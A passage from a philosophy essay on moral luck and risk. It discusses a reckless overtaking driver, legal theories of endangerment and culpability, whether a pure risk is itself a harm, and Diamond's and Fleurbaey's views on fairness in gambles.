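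In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Susan Wolf discusses the same lorry driver and how deeply most of us are committed to judging people only for what depends on their will. She concludes that onlookers should blame the driver who killed a child and the one who did not equally, but that the one who killed the child should feel worse, because a decent person accepts a special connection with the effects of their own actions. Williams had called this sort of feeling "agent-regret", and even a driver who was not at fault at all will have it.

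The driver who got safely past the bend is still to blame on all of these views. The views differ on whether the driver would have been *more* to blame after a crash. Gauguin is a harder case, because his paintings might justify what he did. Getting home safely doesn't justify the driver's risk in that way, because the driver could have got home just as safely by staying behind the lorry.

### Punishing people who hurt nobody

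Criminal law gives some weight to the outcome. Attempted murder usually carries a lighter penalty than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. But the law also punishes people who have hurt nobody. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, makes it an offence to do something reckless that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury.

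In the English case of *R v Parker*, a man started a fire in a semi-detached house while the neighbours in the other half were out. He argued that he had never endangered their lives. The argument failed because he was guilty if he had been reckless about *whether* he would endanger somebody's life.

Legal theorists distinguish *concrete* endangerment, in which somebody is actually in danger, from *abstract* endangerment, in which the conduct is of a kind that tends to endanger people. Parker's fire and the overtaking on the closed road were both abstract endangerment. A law against concrete endangerment alone would cover neither. It would also give little guidance, because people about to take a risk usually can't tell whether the neighbours are out or the road is blocked.

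The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan think that results should make no difference. Their 2009 book *Crime and Culpability*, written with Stephen Morse, bases punishment on the risk that people *believed* they were imposing and their reasons for imposing it. Simons's review of the book, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, describes an example that is nearly the same as the closed-road case. A driver who speeds round a dangerous blind curve deserves the same punishment whether he kills everybody in another car, just misses it, or finds the other lane empty.

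In their best example, twenty people each fire a rifle at a victim to join a gang. Only one rifle holds a live shell, and nobody knows which. The person who happened to have that rifle hardly seems to deserve more punishment than the other nineteen. They also ask why good luck doesn't reduce blame if bad luck adds to it.

They use the defendant's beliefs because they think there is no alternative. Given all the facts, the probability of a crash is 0 or 1, so a court has to leave some facts out. Any choice of which facts a "reasonable person" would have known seems arbitrary to them, and they see the defendant's beliefs as the only natural place to draw the line.

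Simons largely agrees with them about results but is more critical of what follows from relying on beliefs. Under their theory, a driver who never thinks about oncoming traffic would escape punishment, however obvious the danger. A man who walks through a crowd only because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt would be a criminal, even though the risk is tiny. Someone who sticks pins into a doll, sincerely believing this may kill an enemy, would also seem to be guilty.

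Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, rejects their view of results as well. He points out that people have to live with luck in most of life. Suppose two people are walking on a railway, one on the left track and one on the right, and a runaway trolley heads left. The person on the left can't demand that a bystander toss a coin to decide whether to divert it. In the same way, Walen argues, anyone who culpably takes a risk also takes the chance of having to answer for the result. He adds that punishment shows victims that they count, which matters most when somebody has really been harmed. When others carelessly endanger us and nothing happens, we are usually satisfied with a telling-off.

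Walen's railway example shows that people sometimes have to bear their own bad luck, but not that bad luck makes anybody more blameworthy. His other arguments are mainly about what punishment is for. He says, for instance, that a society couldn't police every culpable risk without intolerable intrusion, so it makes sense to focus on those that cause harm. Someone could accept these arguments for longer sentences after a crash and still think a driver who took the same risk without crashing was just as blameworthy.

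### Which probability should a court use?

American courts often say they need an objective probability. In one murder case, two large dogs had killed their owner's neighbour, and the court said the verdict depended partly on whether keeping them had carried a high probability of death. Johnson (2011) agrees with the courts in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, though he accepts that a probability based on all the facts is useless and that any account of what a reasonable person knows about dangerous dogs would be arbitrary.

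Johnson proposes calculating the probability from what the person *knew*. This excludes facts the person was unaware of, and also mistaken beliefs, since nobody can know something false. The Model Penal Code already requires courts to assess a risk based on "the circumstances known to" the defendant. Courts also use this test to decide whether a police officer had enough evidence for a search.

The "objective" figure here is closer to an evidential probability based only on the true part of what the driver believed; it is not an objective chance. The table compares it with the driver's own estimate and with concrete endangerment for three drivers, each of whom has read the traffic counts and has a sleeping passenger.

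| Driver | Risk the driver believed in (Alexander and Ferzan) | Risk on what the driver knew (Johnson) | Was the passenger in the path of harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtakes on the closed road, unaware of the landslip | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | No |
| Overtakes on the open road, feeling lucky | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | Depends on the traffic |
| Overtakes on the open road, having misread a sign and concluded that it is closed | 0 | 1 in 20 | Depends on the traffic |

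On the closed road, Johnson agrees with Alexander and Ferzan that the driver took a 1 in 20 risk with the passenger's life. Only a test of concrete endangerment clears the driver. The theories differ on the other two drivers. It seems wrong that feeling lucky should make overtaking fifty times less serious, which supports Johnson's view. The driver who misread the sign is more sympathetic, and Johnson can allow for that because he uses the probability to decide whether the act was justified and treats the driver's culpability as a separate question.

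People who overestimate a risk are also a problem for Alexander and Ferzan's theory, which bases recklessness on belief. The legal scholar Paul Robinson imagines a professor who takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv, believing from television reports that the city is a war zone. The violence is all in Ramallah, and the children are never in danger. Under the theory, he has still recklessly endangered them. Robinson expects most people would not want to convict him.

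Johnson's test has its own weakness because people can affect what they know. A driver who avoids looking at warning signs knows fewer of the relevant circumstances, which may lower the calculated risk. So this test too needs to set a minimum that a driver must find out.

### Is bearing a risk already a harm?

The sleeping passenger would probably lose a civil suit. Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the branch of law that lets people claim compensation for wrongs. The passenger would meet that requirement if being put at risk were itself a harm.

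Philosophers call a risk *pure* if it never leads to the harm it threatens and the person at risk never knows about it. Most who discuss pure risks use Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests, then look for an interest that a pure risk could set back.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, we would prefer not to be exposed to a chance of harm. Someone who exposes us to one frustrates that preference and makes us worse off, even if the harm never occurs. Finkelstein thinks that only objective risks can make us worse off in this way.

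On John Oberdiek's account, imposing a risk on someone can wrong them without causing any injury, fear or expense, because it can reduce their autonomy. To run our own lives, we need enough acceptable options, and a risk can take some of them away, a loss he describes as non-material. If someone secretly lays a trap on a path, the path is no longer a safe option, even for a walker who never goes that way. Or suppose a bullet passes just by your head and you never notice. One step to the left would have killed you, so for a moment you were less free to move safely.

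Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, finds this an odd account of attempted murder. The victim's complaint is surely that somebody tried to kill them, and losing the option of stepping left is incidental. A person in a coma has no such option to lose, but shooting at them is just as serious. Placani thinks the attempt damages the victim's interest in dignity, meaning their interest in being treated as someone whose life counts. It does so even if somebody knows that the bullet will miss.

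Placani limits this argument to people who aim at harm. She says reckless acts may also damage dignity but doesn't try to work out which ones do. The driver at the bend wasn't trying to hurt the passenger, so her account doesn't settle that case.

If risks are harms, we might count the same injury twice, once as a risk and again as a crash. Placani replies that when the final harm occurs, it absorbs the risk that led to it, as a plant includes the seed it grew from. This prevents double counting for a single victim, but not in the total across all the passengers put at risk. Suppose a court values a death at £2 million and a 1 in 20 risk of death at £100,000. Of twenty sleeping passengers who each face that risk, one dies and nineteen arrive safely. If the dead passenger's family receives £2 million and the others £100,000 each, the drivers pay £3.9 million for twenty trips that were expected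 to kill one person. To avoid this, a court would have to charge for risks or for deaths, but not for both.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe thinks that none of the three accounts succeeds. He objects that a risk in itself can't interfere with anyone's interests. Suppose Beth secretly aims a revolver at Adam. She reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, but the cartridge is a blank. Beth has wronged Adam, but the one in six risk exists only in her estimate, which can't set back his interests.

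Rowe then considers a case in which Adam faces an objective risk. Beth points a gun at him that will fire if a lottery machine draws ball 13 out of 20. Rowe asks when the harm begins. Before Beth starts the machine, there is no risk yet. Once it has drawn a ball, the outcome is settled. So the harm would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor who knows every cause sees that ball 13 won't come up. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of this prediction wouldn't pay a penny to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the risk was doing Adam no harm.

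This is close to the sceptic's argument about the bend, since the predictor uses the outcome to dismiss the risk. A guardian without the prediction would pay a great deal to stop the machine. Rowe anticipates this objection and answers that the harm would then depend on the guardian's ignorance, which brings back subjective risk. His reply seems right if a harm has to be something that happens to Adam. But it doesn't help the sceptic, because Rowe never denies that there was a risk or that Beth wronged Adam by imposing it. He adds only that such wrongs are less serious because the risk is not itself a harm.

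The case of the closed road supports Rowe. The landslip made the passenger as safe as Adam was in front of the blank, and it is hard to name any option or advantage that the passenger lost. Yet the driver treated the passenger's life as less important than saving a minute or two behind a lorry. The passenger can object to that treatment without having lost anything.

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls the idea that pure risks are wrong because they are harmful the "Harm View". Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that even if a few pure risks are harmful, many more matter morally, so harm can't be the reason they matter. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concludes that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk, in the sense of a frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime. Anyone who wants to keep laws against reckless endangerment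 therefore has to show either that the risk was harmful or that the law may punish wrongs that harm nobody.

### One treat and two children

A risk can also seem unfair because of how people share it. Welfare economists distinguish two ways of evaluating a gamble that affects several people. An *ex ante* evaluation works out each person's prospects and then compares them. An *ex post* evaluation judges how good each possible final distribution would be, then averages these judgments, weighted by probability. An ex post evaluation in this sense can be made before anyone knows the result.

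Mongin and Pivato (2018) trace the theory to the economist John Harsanyi's papers of 1953 and 1955. Harsanyi began with two requirements. Society should rank gambles by their expected utility, as a rational individual does, and if everybody prefers one gamble to another, society should prefer it too. He proved that a society meeting both requirements has to rank gambles by adding up people's utilities, perhaps giving some people more weight than others, so the ranking takes no account of how evenly people share the total.

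The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a simple case. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, who want it equally. She can give it to Abigail or toss a coin. *Fairness and risk attitudes* sets out the case in a table like this one.

| | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss the coin | Abigail gets the treat | Benjamin gets the treat |
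| Give it to Abigail | Abigail gets the treat | Abigail gets the treat |

In the heads column, the two choices have the same result. In the tails column, one child gets the treat and the other doesn't, whichever choice the mother makes. If she doesn't mind which child gets it, the coin is no better than the gift in either column, so it seems it can't be better overall. Harsanyi's sum is also no higher for the coin. If the treat is worth 1, both choices produce a total of 1 for certain. But Diamond thought the coin was clearly better, because it gives Benjamin a fair chance.

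An ex ante evaluation can take this into account. One simple rule is to multiply the two children's expected utilities. The direct gift scores 1 × 0 = 0, and the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The drawback is that society no longer ranks gambles by their expected utility.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving moral value to randomising leads to highly counterintuitive policies. An aristocracy, for instance, could be defended as partly fair because birth is as much a matter of luck as a coin toss. A supporter of Diamond could answer that a lottery is fair only among people who already exist and have equal claims, which excludes births.

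Harsanyi's supporters can also accept that lotteries have useful effects. If an army drafts recruits by a fair lottery, morale may be better than if officials choose them. The mother's coin toss may likewise prevent a quarrel. These effects are part of the final outcome, so a sum of utilities can include them. But Diamond's objection is supposed to hold even if Benjamin never finds out how his mother chose.

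Another suggestion is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Benjamin goes without after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Benjamin goes without because his mother never considered him." *Fairness and risk attitudes* agrees that Diamond's point requires care in describing outcomes, but says it is still an open question how to do this and whether it leads to contradictions. One difficulty is that the theory allows any outcome to appear in any gamble, but "after a fair toss" can't appear in a gamble without a toss. The suggestion also affects how we judge past risks, because if the outcome includes the fact that Benjamin had a chance, that fact remains true after he has lost.

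### "You had your chance"

The economist Mark Machina continued the story in 1989. The mother prefers tossing the coin to giving the treat to Abigail, and Benjamin gets her to put this in writing. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then produces the signed statement and demands another toss, since his mother said she would rather toss a coin than give Abigail the treat. Machina expects any mother would refuse and tell him he has had his chance.

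Benjamin's argument looks strong if only the future counts. His mother faces the same two options as before, a gift to Abigail or a toss, and she preferred the toss. By that reasoning she would have to toss again whenever either child lost, and nobody would ever eat the treat. Critics therefore call preferences like hers inconsistent. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply that these critics assume *consequentialism*, which here means that a choice may depend only on what can still happen. People with preferences like the mother's reject that assumption from the start, so the toss Benjamin lost still counts for her even though it is over.

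Whether it should count depends on why she cared about the toss. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) discusses whether people's attitudes to uncertain prospects are among their ends, or only reflect the value of the possible outcomes. If giving each child a chance is one of the mother's ends, she achieved it with the first toss and has no reason for a second. If the coin was only a means to a good outcome, it is less clear why she preferred to toss it, since she didn't mind who won.

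The same reasoning applies to dangerous gambles. Suppose a job has to be done twice, a week apart, and each time it carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing whoever does it. Ann does it in the first week and is unharmed. In the second week, the job is equally dangerous for Ann and Bob. If only the future counts, there is no reason to choose Bob over Ann. Most people would say it is Bob's turn, because they count the risk Ann has already borne, even though it did her no harm and, at least on Lewis's view, her chance of having died in the first week is now 0.

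A sceptic who thinks Ann's safe return shows there was no risk can't explain why it is Bob's turn. Rowe can, because a burden may count when people share out work even if it isn't a harm. The case is less clear if the job turns out to have been safe in the first week for a reason nobody knew at the time. Ann still accepted a risk on the evidence she had, and that seems enough to make it Bob's turn. The case of the mother's coin is more doubtful. If the coin turns out to have had two heads, Benjamin never had an objective chance, and he could fairly complain even if his mother tossed it in good faith.

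It is also unclear how far back to look. Suppose Benjamin loses ten fair tosses for ten treats. The probability of this is 1 in 1,024. If only past chances matter, he has no complaint, because every toss was fair. Many parents would give him the eleventh treat anyway, because they care about how their children end up as well as the chances each child had.

### The case for judging final outcomes

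The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that concern about inequality should focus on how people end up. He keeps Harsanyi's requirement that society rank gambles by their expected value, but drops the rule that society must always prefer a gamble that everybody prefers.

Suppose two people can each have a well-being of 4.5 for certain, or they can take a gamble in which a coin decides which of them gets 9 and which gets 1. The gamble gives each an average of 5, so both prefer it if they care only about their own average. Both want the gamble because neither knows who will lose, and once they find out, the loser will wish they had taken the 4.5. Fleurbaey thinks we needn't defer to an agreement that depends on this ignorance, since we already know that one person will end up with 9 and the other with 1.

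His method scores each final distribution by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everybody had it. When people are unequal, the score is lower than the average by an amount that depends on how much inequality matters. One possible formula averages the square roots of people's well-being levels and squares the result. For the distribution of 9 and 1, the square roots are 3 and 1, their average is 2, and the score is 4. That is worse than a guaranteed 4.5, so society should reject the gamble.

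If the two people would instead both get 9 or both get 1, the scores are 9 and 1, with an average of 5. Society should then accept the gamble, as both of them want. Each person's prospects are the same in the two gambles, so a purely ex ante evaluation must rate them equally.

This method gives the mother no reason to toss a coin, because one child ends up with the treat either way. Fleurbaey's supporters can count the fair chance as part of how well each child's life goes, but then they need the same fuller descriptions of outcomes that cause difficulties for everyone else.

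A gamble that happened to end well can still get a bad score under Fleurbaey's ex post evaluation, unlike under the sceptic's. Fleurbaey judges final outcomes but averages over every outcome that was possible on the evidence, so the driver's overtaking scores badly even though the passenger slept safely through it.

More surprisingly, his method can favour risking a catastrophe over accepting a single certain death. Suppose one policy will certainly kill exactly one person out of 1,000, chosen at random, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of them. Each person faces the same risk under both policies, and the expected number of deaths is one. If being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, the formula gives about 0.998 for the certain death and 0.999 for the possible catastrophe. It slightly favours risking everyone because nobody then ends up worse off than anybody else.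 Many people would choose the single death. If the 1,000 were the whole human race, they would have a further reason to, since the formula leaves out everyone who might have lived later.
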